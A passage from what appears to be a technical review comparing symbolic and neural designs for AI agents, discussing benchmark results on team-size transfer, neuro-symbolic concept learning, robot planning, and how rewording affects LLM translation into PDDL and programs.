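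Programs do have one advantage over ordinary attention, because argmax picks the highest-scoring agent however many agents there are. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that softmax has to spread its weight more thinly as the set grows if the scores stay within a fixed range. With N agents and a gap of δ between the highest and lowest scores, no agent's weight can exceed e^δ ÷ N. For example, if one agent scores 3 points above all the others, which are equal, its weight is 0.91 among three agents, 0.69 among ten and 0.17 among a hundred. Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharply concentrated on the right item at those sizes but became spread out in larger sets.

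However, a network can also learn to make a hard choice. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) trained a layer to do so on the same kind of task, again with at most 16 items. In all ten training runs, the layer was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384. A similar network trained with a soft count fell to 42% at 4,096 items, but replacing the soft count with a hard one, without retraining, made it almost always right. Finding a maximum is much simpler than steering a team, but the result shows that exact selection at any size doesn't require a written program.

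### Fewer messages, but no new team sizes

To find their programs, Inala and colleagues first trained a transformer in which every agent listened to every other. They then used a random search to look for a program that led to nearly the same movements with fewer messages. Finally, they retrained the transformer, using the program to set which others each agent listened to.

They tested the programs on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. In one, up to four groups cross the same space, and in another, three groups move between neighbouring squares of a grid. In both, the programs performed about as well as the full transformer and put the smallest communication load on the busiest agent. In the third task, where agents divide a set of goals among themselves, the programs did slightly worse than the full transformer but still kept that load low. They also performed well in a version of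 the grid task where half of the communication links failed, although they needed four rules there instead of two.

Much of the saving comes from the random rule. In a neural alternative, each agent listened only to the few others with the highest attention weights, and many agents often chose the same one. Programs without the random operation also overloaded some agents in the first two tasks.

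These are useful results about communication, but they don't test generalisation to new team sizes. The number of groups in the crossing task varies from game to game, but in the same way in training and testing. In the goal-dividing task, the full policy couldn't run with an extra agent and goal without changes. Its network outputs one weight per goal, so a network for ten goals has no output for an eleventh.

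Several papers have tested policies written as programs on unfamiliar problems and concluded that they generalise better than neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined four of these papers and found that the networks generalised just as well after simple changes. These included using simpler networks, giving them the same sparse observations as the programs, and rewarding caution, such as driving slowly. This weakens the case for symbols, since some of the earlier gap came from what the networks observed and how researchers trained them. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need constructs such as stacks, and they want benchmarks that test this.

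### Prompts as symbols

Of the three groups, only Zhou and colleagues used language models, but they mean something different by "symbolic". Their symbols are an agent's prompts, its tools and the pipeline that connects its steps. After the agent attempts a task, a model writes a critique of the attempt. It then works backwards from the last step to the first, commenting on how each step contributed, and further prompts use those comments to rewrite the agent. The procedure imitates how neural networks learn from errors, with text in place of numbers. It mainly produces more prompts, which a model again has to interpret, and it doesn't produce a concept library.

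Here are the percentages of problems solved on MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs):

| Method | MATH, GPT-3.5 | MATH, GPT-4 | HumanEval, GPT-3.5 | HumanEval, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built agent | 23.8 | 56.0 | 59.5 | 85.0 |
| Same agent, each prompt optimised separately | 22.5 | 57.2 | 63.5 | 82.3 |
| DSPy, an automatic search over prompts | 17.3 | 48.4 | 66.7 | 77.3 |
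| Zhou and colleagues' method | 38.8 | 60.7 | 64.5 | 85.8 |

If anything, these numbers fit the first half of the DR. WELL claim better than the second. With the same GPT-4 model, the success rate on MATH ranged from 48.4% to 60.7% depending on how the researchers obtained the prompts and pipeline. But the prompts differed in content as well as wording, so this range does not measure prompt sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues also found that the result depended on the starting agent, and that elaborate starting designs tended to make performance unstable. They did not vary the number of agents.

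### Changing the team size without symbols

Trained networks can transfer to other team sizes without any symbolic vocabulary, at least over a small range. *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) trained agents in teams of five and tested them in teams of two to eight without retraining. These are the success rates in percent when all agents could communicate:

| Task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (trained) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
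|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 |
| Formation | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 |
| Line | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 |

Adding one agent caused a limited drop in performance, but adding three ruined performance on two of the tasks. No teams were trained at the other sizes for comparison, so some of the drop in larger teams may come from a harder task. Task difficulty is a less plausible explanation for the 1% result in formation with two agents, since arranging two agents is hardly more difficult than arranging five.

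Restricting communication had mixed effects. With eight agents, it raised success in coverage from 41% to 74%, but with six agents, it lowered success in formation from 91% to 34%. Inala and colleagues did demonstrate a reduction in messages, but these results show that sending fewer messages doesn't reliably improve transfer.

The object-collecting agents of Takahagi and colleagues, described in the first section, do have a baseline for teams of up to five. Five copies of a policy from a four-agent team earned 3.6% less reward than a team trained at five. Four copies earned 7.1% less than a team trained at four, so replacing varied policies with identical ones did at least as much harm as adding an agent. Three copies earned 12.6% more than a team trained at three, but that team had only a third as much training. After 5,000 more episodes of training, the five copies outperformed a team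 trained from scratch for 50,000.

The papers that Nourzad and colleagues cite give good reasons to use symbols when training a team by reinforcement learning. Splitting a task speeds up learning, and a short program can greatly reduce the number of messages. But an LLM agent that isn't trained on the task doesn't get the first benefit, and neither benefit makes an agent less sensitive to wording. The ALFWorld experiments are much better evidence of that sensitivity than the paper cited for it. To show an advantage with team size, a symbolic design would have to transfer better than networks like these to sizes on which neither had trained. None of the three cited papers made that comparison.

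## Concepts built from programs and neural networks, tested on unseen tasks

Some researchers in robotics and image understanding have tested symbolic and neural designs under conditions that neither was built for. They add objects, change the rules or set new goals. Every system in this section acts alone, so the results aren't direct evidence about team size, but they show how well symbolic concepts carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

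### A concept in three parts

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2025), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, use the narrower sense of "concept" that the first section mentioned. For them, a concept is a triple:

c = ⟨parameters, program, neural networks⟩

The parameters are the things the concept applies to. The program defines how to compute the concept and combine it with others. The neural part connects it to what a camera sees or what a motor does. The concept "orange", for example, is

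orange = ⟨x, filter(x, ORANGE), ORANGE⟩

Here x is an object and ORANGE is a learned list of numbers. A vision network produces a similar list for each object. The built-in function "filter" scores how orange the object is by comparing the two lists, for instance by their cosine, as BINDIntent does with words. A relation such as "left of" has two parameters and scores pairs of objects.

An action has a longer program, with a precondition, a postcondition and a controller that generates motor commands. For "put x left of y", the precondition is that the robot holds x, and the postcondition is that x is left of y. The controller here is a learned network, whereas in DR. WELL it is ordinary code.

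To carry out "push the orange cylinder", the robot combines three concepts. It scores every object for "orange" and for "cylinder", finds the object that fits both, and passes it to "push". With invented scores, and multiplication as a simple way to combine them:

| Object | Orange | Cylinder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange cylinder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Orange cube | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Blue cylinder | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
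| Grey ball | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A system can learn "orange" and "cylinder" from pictures and "push" from recordings of robots, so it doesn't need an example of a robot pushing an orange cylinder. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten actions make 30 concepts, which combine into 1,000 instructions. This saving depends on the concepts being fairly independent. A ball rolls away when pushed and a cube doesn't, so a robot that learned "push" only from cubes may fail with a ball.

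### Four promises, tested mostly on pictures

Mao and colleagues expect systems with this design to learn from less data, handle new combinations of familiar parts (compositional generalisation), add concepts over time (continual learning), and reuse concepts in a new kind of task without retraining them (zero-shot transfer).

Most of their evidence comes from the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NS-CL), a 2019 system that answers questions about pictures of simple coloured shapes. It learns from pictures, questions and answers, without labels on the objects. One network finds the objects, another translates the question into a program, and ordinary code runs the program. The code uses probabilities instead of a yes or no at each step, so training can trace a wrong answer back through the program and correct the networks. NS-CL starts with short questions about scenes of at most three objects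 and learns relations such as "right of" later.

NS-CL answered 98.9% of the test questions correctly after training on a tenth of the data from CLEVR, a standard set of such pictures and questions. Mao and colleagues report that this was 14% ahead of all baselines. After training on small scenes and simple questions, NS-CL also handled larger scenes and more complex questions, on which every baseline did significantly worse.

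The other two promises have less evidence behind them. For continual learning, a later system called FALCON learns a new visual concept from one or a few pictures, plus sentences that relate it to known concepts, such as "X is a kind of Y". For transfer, the researchers reused NS-CL's visual concepts to find pictures that match a caption like "There is a box right of a cylinder". Only the part that translates sentences into programs had to learn something new. The baselines couldn't do this task without changes, so there are no scores to compare. Another group used visual concepts learned this way in a robot, but had to train its movements separately.

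None of these systems is an LLM agent. NS-CL and FALCON answer questions, and the robot acts through trained networks. In some later systems, an LLM translates the user's request into a program and invents names for any new concepts. The LLM can make translation errors, which the next section discusses. A concept library shared across different kinds of tasks is still a plan. According to Mao and colleagues, researchers have built the existing systems in isolation, with little shared knowledge.

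### Rules that an agent can revise

NeSyC, by Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NESYC*, does use an LLM in an agent. It learns rules about when an action is possible and what the action changes. The LLM turns the agent's experiences into symbolic facts and proposes rules to explain them. A logic solver, which is ordinary software, then checks each set of rules against actions that succeeded and actions that failed:

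score = share of successes the rules allow − share of failures the rules allow

Suppose the record has ten successful and ten failed attempts to pick something up. The rule "the agent can pick up any object if its hand is empty" allows all ten successes but also seven of the failures, so it scores 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. Adding "and the object is narrow enough to grip" might allow nine successes and one failure, for a score of 0.8. NeSyC gives more weight to experiences from the current environment than to older ones. The solver plans with the best rules found, and whenever an action fails, NeSyC adds the failure to the record and revises the rules.

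Choi and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, in VirtualHome (another household simulation), in a simplified Minecraft and in RLBench, which simulates a robot arm. The agents began with a few expert examples from a static version of each environment. In the hardest version, the states of objects, the goals and the preconditions of actions changed unpredictably during a game. The table shows success rates in percent for the static version and this changing one. AutoGen, a group of prompted LLM agents that talk to each other, was the strongest baseline without symbolic planning. CLMASP plans with expert-written rules that it cannot revise. All three systems used GPT-4o.

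| Environment | AutoGen, static | AutoGen, changing | CLMASP, static | CLMASP, changing | NeSyC, static | NeSyC, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 58.5 | 30.9 | 88.5 | 23.8 | 82.9 | 70.7 |
| VirtualHome | 44.3 | 18.9 | 76.4 | 0.0 | 82.3 | 77.5 |
| Minecraft | 51.1 | 25.6 | 94.4 | 48.9 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| RLBench | 43.3 | 21.7 | 94.5 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 79.0 |

CLMASP's expert rules gave the best results in three of the four static environments, but when conditions changed, CLMASP did worse than the prompted agents in three of the four. A symbolic design can be more fragile than prompting because a solver follows an outdated rule exactly, while an LLM may ignore it or try something else. NeSyC was stable because it could revise its rules.

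Another test in ALFWorld separates the effect of the rules from that of the solver. Choi and colleagues kept NeSyC's method of learning rules but had the LLM plan by reasoning step by step in symbols. Success fell from 82.9% to 71.5% in the static version, and from 70.7% to 27.6% in the changing one. When they kept the solver but used a simple prompt for proposing rules instead of the structured one, success fell to 41.5% and 36.6%. Worse rules hurt about equally in both versions, while removing the solver hurt mainly when conditions changed. This is among the best evidence for the claim about symbols, because the solver made the same agent both better and more stable. However, the test used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models plan much better.

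Learning the rules also takes a capable model. In a test of seven LLMs, revision raised the success rate from 64.2% to 90.2% when GPT-4o learned the rules, but lowered it from 43.9% to 40.2% when the small Llama-3-8B did.

The researchers had ChatGPT rephrase the benchmarks' standard instructions, so they tested NeSyC and the baselines on varied wording. They didn't report separate results for the original wording, so their results don't show whether NeSyC is less sensitive to rephrasing. Like the other symbolic systems, NeSyC still depends on translating each instruction correctly.

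### Plans compiled into a small model

A symbolic planner can be slow and needs complete information, so *NeSyPr* (Choi, Kim and Woo, 2025) uses one only during training. The planner solves 20 to 549 practice problems, depending on the environment, and a small language model learns to produce the same plans.

During training, the model also learns a fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers) that serve as building blocks for procedures. At each layer, it keeps a memory of the current situation, splits that memory into pieces, and replaces each piece with the nearest vector in the set. A new task may need only a new combination of these vectors. Removing the set lowered success on unfamiliar Minecraft problems from 65.2% to 47.9%.

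In use, the agent has no planner and learns only whether each task succeeded. It stores the combinations from successful and failed tasks separately, and uses both to choose each next token of its plan:

score = log p⁺ − log p⁻

Here p⁺ is the token's probability when the model draws on past successes, and p⁻ is its probability when the model draws on past failures. If "open" has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, it scores log 4, or about 1.4, while "take", with 0.5 and 0.5, scores 0. The agent then favours "open", although "take" was slightly more likely based on past successes alone. To rule out very unlikely tokens, the agent considers only those with at least a tenth of the highest p⁺.

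The next table gives success rates in percent on three groups of tasks: those used in training, the same goals with objects in new places, and entirely new tasks. Optimus-2 is a trained agent with a memory, and ReAct is a prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. By default, the models had only half a billion parameters.

| Environment and method | Training tasks | New layouts | New tasks |
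|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, NeSyPr | 89.8 | 78.9 | 61.1 |
| VirtualHome, Optimus-2 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 44.0 |
| VirtualHome, ReAct | 63.6 | 54.7 | 32.7 |
| ALFWorld, NeSyPr | 69.6 | 61.1 | 59.7 |
| ALFWorld, Optimus-2 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 49.1 |
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 46.3 | 12.8 | 2.9 |

NeSyPr's results against Optimus-2 look mostly like outcome Y in the first section, where the symbolic design is better everywhere but no more stable. In ALFWorld, NeSyPr led by 10 points on training tasks and 11 on new ones. Its lead was clearly larger only on new tasks in VirtualHome, at 17 points. ReAct did very badly in ALFWorld, but a model this small is a poor test of prompting.

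A separate comparison included larger models. With Llama 3.1-8B, NeSyPr succeeded 89.0% of the time, while a prompting method that fills in stored reasoning templates succeeded 53.0% of the time. The same prompting method reached 92.1% with GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 took 22 seconds per plan and NeSyPr took 5, which matters for a robot. So learning from a symbolic planner is a good way to make a small model plan quickly and succeed almost as often as a stronger model that is only prompted.

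NeSyPr also blurs the line between the two designs, because once trained it is itself a prompt-driven policy. The symbols are in its training plans and in its input, which lists the goal and the observations as symbolic facts. The input is therefore very regular, and the tests didn't include requests in ordinary language that someone could reword.

### A fourth block in the Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, which tested both designs on a larger puzzle than either had trained on. A simulated robot arm had to move a tower of blocks from the leftmost of three platforms to the rightmost, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. Moving three blocks takes at least 7 moves, and moving four takes at least 15.

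The neural design was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs the robot's movements. Duggan and colleagues trained one version on the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi". They trained another to follow short commands such as "Pick the blue block", and then gave it the correct command at every step.

The neurosymbolic design learned symbolic rules and a separate movement network for each skill, both from demonstrations. A classical planner (a search program) worked out the moves, and the networks carried them out.

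The table gives success rates in percent. The "expected" columns give the rate for the whole task if each move succeeded independently at the single-move rate. For π0 with one instruction and three blocks, that is 0.87⁷, or 38%.

| Design | Single move | 3 blocks | Expected | 4 blocks | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic | 99.0 | 95 | 93 | 78 | 86 |
| π0, one instruction | 87.0 | 34 | 38 | 0 | 12 |
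| π0, correct commands | 59.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With three blocks, the difference in accuracy on single moves would produce a gap about this large. The errors weren't independent, since many of π0's games failed within the first few moves, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute most failures to imprecise movements rather than a wrong order of moves. A symbolic plan is of little use if the robot can't carry out the steps, and the version of π0 that received a perfect plan did worst.

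With four blocks, π0 showed a different weakness. Given one instruction, it won none of 50 games, though it should have won about six if it had kept its single-move accuracy. Both versions seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks. The first move of the four-block puzzle is to put the top block on the middle platform, but π0 put it on the right one, even when the command was correct. In this case, the neurosymbolic robot did generalise better.

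It is harder to tell how much of that is due to the symbols. The neurosymbolic robot learned from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, while π0 had 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. But people had also labelled the neurosymbolic robot's demonstrations to show which situations led to which others, and a separate object detector located each block. Its movement networks then used positions relative to the gripper, which look much the same however many blocks are on the table. π0 wasn't given these positions and had to learn from images. Giving it the same position data would help separate the effect of the symbols from that of the position data.

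Training the neurosymbolic design took 34 minutes and 0.85 megajoules, while training each version of π0 took about 40 hours and 65 to 69 megajoules.

A second comparison favours a symbolic layer. The system in *NS-VLA* (2026) splits an instruction into a list of basic actions and has a neural network carry out each one. On long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, it completed 57.9% of what remained after the first basic action, against 40.9% for general-purpose VLAs and 25.0% for VLAs trained by imitation. But in *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a VLA's success on LIBERO's long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. The two papers use different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but a VLA's low score may reflect its training more than its lack of a symbolic layer.

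### Who supplied the structure?

These tests arguably favour symbolic methods. The Tower of Hanoi consists of a few blocks, three places and one rule, so symbols can describe it completely. Questions about coloured shapes are similar, and NS-CL's built-in operations, such as "filter", were designed for them. But a household robot also has to detect whether a spatula is too greasy to grip, and it could not use "greasy" in its plans until someone had thought to include that concept.

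A robot can learn its own concepts. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts with basic skills, such as picking and placing, and the types of objects around it. The system then invents predicates, which are yes-or-no properties such as "the robot is holding this block". Each predicate is a short program that can query a vision-language model (an LLM that also accepts images). The program for "holding" first checks whether the gripper is open. If it isn't, the program crops the camera image to the gripper and the block, and uses the model to check whether the robot is holding the block.

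VisualPredicator learns by planning with its current predicates and observing what goes wrong. If a skill works in some situations and fails in others, VisualPredicator gives the vision-language model examples of both and prompts it to write a program that tells them apart. The system then searches for a small set of predicates that accurately predicts when skills will work, and plans again.

Some predicates build on others, which helps with larger tasks. A block counts as on a plate if it sits directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate. This definition works for towers of any height, including those the robot never saw in training.

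Liang and colleagues trained the robot on 5 to 20 small tasks in each of five simulated environments, then tested it on 50 tasks with more objects and more complex goals:

| Environment | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cover targets with blocks | 2 blocks | 3 blocks |
| The same, with some blocks too heavy to lift | 2 blocks | 3 blocks |
| Build towers | 3 or 4 blocks | 5 or 6 blocks |
| Make and pour coffee | 1 cup | 2 or 3 cups |
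| Balance a beam to switch on a machine | 2 or 4 blocks | 4 or 6 blocks |

In the last environment, the machine works only if both sides of the beam hold the same number of blocks, and nobody tells the robot this. VisualPredicator solved nearly all test tasks in every environment, about as many as a planner with hand-designed predicates. A vision-language model that wrote plans directly did adequately on simple tasks but often produced impossible plans on harder ones, such as taking a block from the middle of a stack. The comparison is not quite fair, because only VisualPredicator had a chance to practise.

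Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made a somewhat fairer comparison in *ExoPredicator*, using environments where things also happen without the robot, such as water heating up or dominoes falling. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the demonstrations their own system had learned from. Gemini did well when a test task resembled a demonstration, such as pouring more cups of coffee. It did much worse when success depended on a rule the robot had to find by trial and error, for example that a plant grows only if the watering jug matches the colour of its pot. ExoPredicator solved nearly all held-out tasks in three environments and over 80% in the other two, but it still had an advantage because only ExoPredicator could practise.

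The same experiments show that learned concepts only partly answer the objection. VisualPredicator struggled, although the researchers gave it all the predicates it needed. Its rules link every change to one of the robot's own actions, so it couldn't properly represent a jug that keeps filling while the robot does something else. ExoPredicator can, because its designers added a kind of rule for processes that run by themselves and take time. A robot can therefore learn which concepts it needs, but people still supply its basic skills and choose the form of its rules to suit the kind of world it will work in.

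Learned rules can also be wrong. ExoPredicator learned that water spills when no jug is under the tap, but not that it spills when the jug is full. That mistake is easy to find in a written rule. A later section covers the separate question of whether named concepts really explain a system's behaviour.

### Frontier models without a solver

Several of the baselines above look weak partly because they used older or smaller models to plan. When Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle and explained the rules, 84% of its plans were optimal and the rest were invalid. Two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, produced no valid plans.

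Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested planning on a much larger scale. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including block-stacking puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had to write out the whole plan without tools, and a program checked it. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string that gave no hint of its meaning.

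| Planner | Tasks solved | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planner, and newer models have come out since. The advantage that a solver gave NeSyC over GPT-4o may therefore be much smaller today, at least in the tasks an agent can solve. Results varied widely between domains. Gemini did far better at making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 of 45 tasks against 23 for Scorpion Maidu) and far worse at planning for planetary rovers (16 against 31). Classical planners also need much less computation, often solving a task within seconds on a single processor core.

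Since each model plans alone, any loss caused by the random names is a defect. DeepSeek-R1 lost 41% of the tasks it had solved, GPT-5 lost 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Gemini may have lost fewer partly because it recognised familiar puzzles. Its written reasoning showed that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But in the four it never identified, it lost only seven tasks in total. The classical planners lost none, but Gemini is now almost as stable.

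Each model still received a symbolic description of its task in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The description listed all the objects, relations and actions, with the preconditions and effects of every action. Corrêa and colleagues therefore show that a strong LLM may no longer need a symbolic solver to plan well. They did not test whether it could plan well without the symbolic description, which a person or program would first have to write for a real kitchen.

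For smaller models, a solver still seems to help a lot. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model explores a simulated home and records what it finds as symbolic facts. The system then searches for a plan and allows only actions whose preconditions hold. With this help, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters substantially outperformed larger models that chose their actions directly from images.

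## Programs written by a language model, and errors in translation

Researchers often have a language model write symbolic descriptions like those that Corrêa and colleagues gave their models. The model can translate a request into a planning file for a solver, or write a whole program that then acts in its place. Such an agent doesn't need the model for every move, so rewording the request has fewer chances to affect it. But the translation still starts from the user's words, and a mistake in it can make everything that follows wrong.

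### An agent whose behaviour is a program

*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABCAgent, a system in which a language model writes a Python program for a task and an ordinary interpreter runs it. The program begins with its parameters, followed by its logic. The parameters are the values that may differ in the next task of the same family.

One of their examples comes from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each of 100 templates has 50 versions with different names and numbers. The problem is to find the combined length of some remoras (small fish) as a percentage of the length of a whale. The program does this:

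- Parameters: whale 10 feet, 8 remoras, 3 inches each
- Combined length: 8 × 3 ÷ 12 = 2 feet
- Answer: 2 ÷ 10 = 20%

Another version has an 80-foot whale and 30-inch remoras. With these values, the same program gets 20 feet and 25%.

Before ABCAgent stores a program, the model proposes variants of the task, such as one with fewer remoras, and the interpreter runs the program on them. If the output doesn't change as it should, ABCAgent rejects the program. This catches programs that list a parameter but never use it.

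When a similar task arrives, the language model makes one short call to read the new values from the text and another to verify the result. If the check fails, the model revises the program, which must still solve the earlier tasks. A program can also hand a hard-to-code step back to the model. Of the stored programs, 7.1% did this for GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, and none did for GSM-Symbolic. The model therefore still interprets each new task but rarely chooses the next step.

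### Success and cost

Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent with a prompt-driven agent that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stored no programs. For customer-service tasks, the prompt-driven agent was the standard one supplied with the benchmark. The last column is the prompt-driven agent's cost divided by ABCAgent's, so ABCAgent was cheaper where the number is above 1.

| Tasks | Prompt-driven, % | ABCAgent, % | Cost ratio |
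|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 76.4 | 72.7 | 0.90 |
| Variants of GAIA tasks | 59.5 | 57.1 | 1.24 |
| Single office tasks in a browser | 84.9 | 62.4 | 0.41 |
| Office tasks with loops and branches | 58.3 | 64.3 | 1.02 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 97.3 | 98.3 | 6.97 |
| Telecom customer service, all four trials right | 47.4 | 71.9 | 12.93 |
| Airline customer service, all four trials right | 58.0 | 60.0 | 5.66 |

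The savings come from reusing programs. ABCAgent solved 92.6% of the GSM-Symbolic problems without writing a new program, but only 20.1% of the GAIA variants. The customer-service ratios exclude the one-off cost of writing the program. ABCAgent recovered that cost after about one and a half passes through the telecom tasks and two and a half through the airline tasks.

On single office tasks, which offer nothing to reuse, ABCAgent cost about 2.4 times as much as the other agent and succeeded less often. The 22-point gap in accuracy is more likely a real weakness than bad luck, although Qi and colleagues call the two agents statistically indistinguishable because the p-value of 0.041 misses their strict threshold of 0.01. In 22 of ABCAgent's 35 failures, the browser ended up on the wrong page, often because an order never reached its confirmation page. The researchers suspect that the programs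 didn't check which page they had left open. An agent that looks at the page after every click has more chances to notice that it is on the wrong one.

The telecom result is the best one for ABCAgent, but ABCAgent wrote its program from transcripts of earlier runs, which the prompt-driven agent never saw. In a separate experiment, the prompt-driven agent succeeded in 60.3% of single trials without the transcripts and 67.1% with them, compared with 78.9% for ABCAgent. The transcripts account for about 7 points of the 19-point gap between the agents. Much of the other 12 probably comes from writing the behaviour as a program, although the agents also ran on different harnesses.

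### Robust to what?

The paper's title describes its agents as "robust", and the experiments test this with repeated runs of one task, new names and numbers, slightly altered tasks, and longer loops. Qi and colleagues did not test whether the agents handle a task the same way when it is reworded without changing its meaning.

ABCAgent was only a little more stable than the standard agent on repeated runs. In telecom, it succeeded in 81.6% of single trials and got all four trials right on 71.9% of tasks, a drop of 10 points. The standard agent dropped 13 points, from 60.8% to 47.4%. Most of ABCAgent's lead in the table therefore reflects a higher success rate, as in outcome Y in the first section. New names and numbers hardly affected either agent.

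A rewording could still affect ABCAgent when the model reads the parameter values for a new task. In one GAIA variant, the task was to find the second-longest word on a board of letters. The notes at the top of the program described the task correctly, but the model set the parameter for word rank to 1, which means the longest word, so the program returned "briniest" instead of "pointrel". A person could find this mistake, a single wrong number, without running the program, whereas the prompt-driven agent left no program to inspect.

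In office tasks where the program creates or edits many records in a loop, a mistake tends to repeat across records rather than compound. Nearly all the errors were in fields that the program got wrong on at least 80% of the records, and errors didn't become more frequent as the loop got longer. With 30 records per task, ABCAgent got 63.9% of records right and the prompt-driven agent got 53.3%. When the researchers removed the check on variants, ABCAgent got none right. One program ignored its input and wrote the same values into every record.

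### From a description to a planning file

ABCAgent's tests don't measure how much a rewording changes what a model writes. Studies of PDDL, the planning language in which Corrêa and colleagues described their tasks, come closer to measuring this. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the possible facts and actions, including each action's preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

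In BlocksWorld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, the action "pick up" looks like this in plain words:

- Preconditions: the block is clear (nothing is on top of it), it is on the table, and the arm is empty
- Effects: the arm holds the block, and none of the preconditions is true any more

In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had models write both PDDL files from descriptions in three styles. Descriptions in the most rigid style are close to PDDL, with lines such as "the following facts need to be true: clear block, block on table, arm-empty". Those in the natural style state only that the arm can move "the top block from any stack".

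Models often left out "clear", which means that a block has nothing on it. A person understands this about a top block without being told. If "clear" is missing from the preconditions, the solver may plan to pull a block out from under another one. If it is missing from the starting facts, the rules don't allow the arm to pick anything up, and the solver finds no plan.

The same models also wrote plans directly from the same descriptions. The table gives the percentage of 100 BlocksWorld problems with a correct plan.

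| Model and output | Rigid | In between | Natural | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PDDL | 89 | 67 | 60 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, plan | 29 | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| o3-mini, PDDL | 94 | 70 | 68 | 26 |
| o3-mini, plan | 96 | 87 | 87 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, PDDL | 84 | 75 | 81 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plan | 86 | 85 | 91 | 6 |

This is very close to the comparison called for in the first section, and it goes against the claim that symbols make agents more stable. GPT-4o did much better with PDDL under every wording, but its results also varied much more. o3-mini did worse with PDDL and was less stable. The difference in spread for DeepSeek-R1 is small enough to be noise. But in Logistics, a harder package-delivery domain, DeepSeek-R1's success rate with PDDL fell from 64% under the rigid wording to 9% under the natural one, while its success rate with direct plans fell from 22% to 12%.

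The natural descriptions leave some facts for the reader to infer, so they are not pure paraphrases. This makes the test harder than rewording alone would, but people normally write this way. All of these models are old, and current ones probably infer more of the missing facts.

The symbolic design was more stable when the names changed, though it was less stable when the descriptions became more natural. In a version of BlocksWorld with nonsense names, where "pick up" becomes "attack", GPT-4o solved 70% of problems through PDDL and none directly. o3-mini solved 95% through PDDL and 74% directly. The names again had no effect on the solver, and the descriptions were worded so rigidly that they left little to infer.

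Models that write formal descriptions can lose even their advantage on tasks with nonsense names. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to each task, for example that the yellow block must move right after the red one. This often halved the number of correct plans, whether the model wrote PDDL or planned directly. The models that wrote formal descriptions had held up well with nonsense names, but the extra sentence cut their success on those tasks by two thirds or more. Some of that loss may not be fragility, because an added rule also makes the task harder.

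Translation into formal mathematics is also sensitive to phrasing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), models translated proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of fully correct translations ranged from 17.2% to 22.5% depending on how the proof was phrased. Some paraphrases helped, raising one smaller model's share from 1.2% to 12.7%. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found that paraphrases changed both whether a translation was valid and whether it kept the original meaning.

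### Finer symbols and a block that moves

In PDDL, people usually choose symbols that match ordinary words. A trained agent can also form its own symbols, which may not match anything a person would say. *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) tests whether language models can translate into symbols like these.

The agent is a simulated four-legged robot trained with STAR, a reinforcement-learning method. During training, STAR divides the space into increasingly fine regions, grouping positions from which the robot can reach similar places. In the Ant Maze task, the robot walks around a wall to its goal. In Ant Fall, it pushes a block into a pit and walks over the block to cross.

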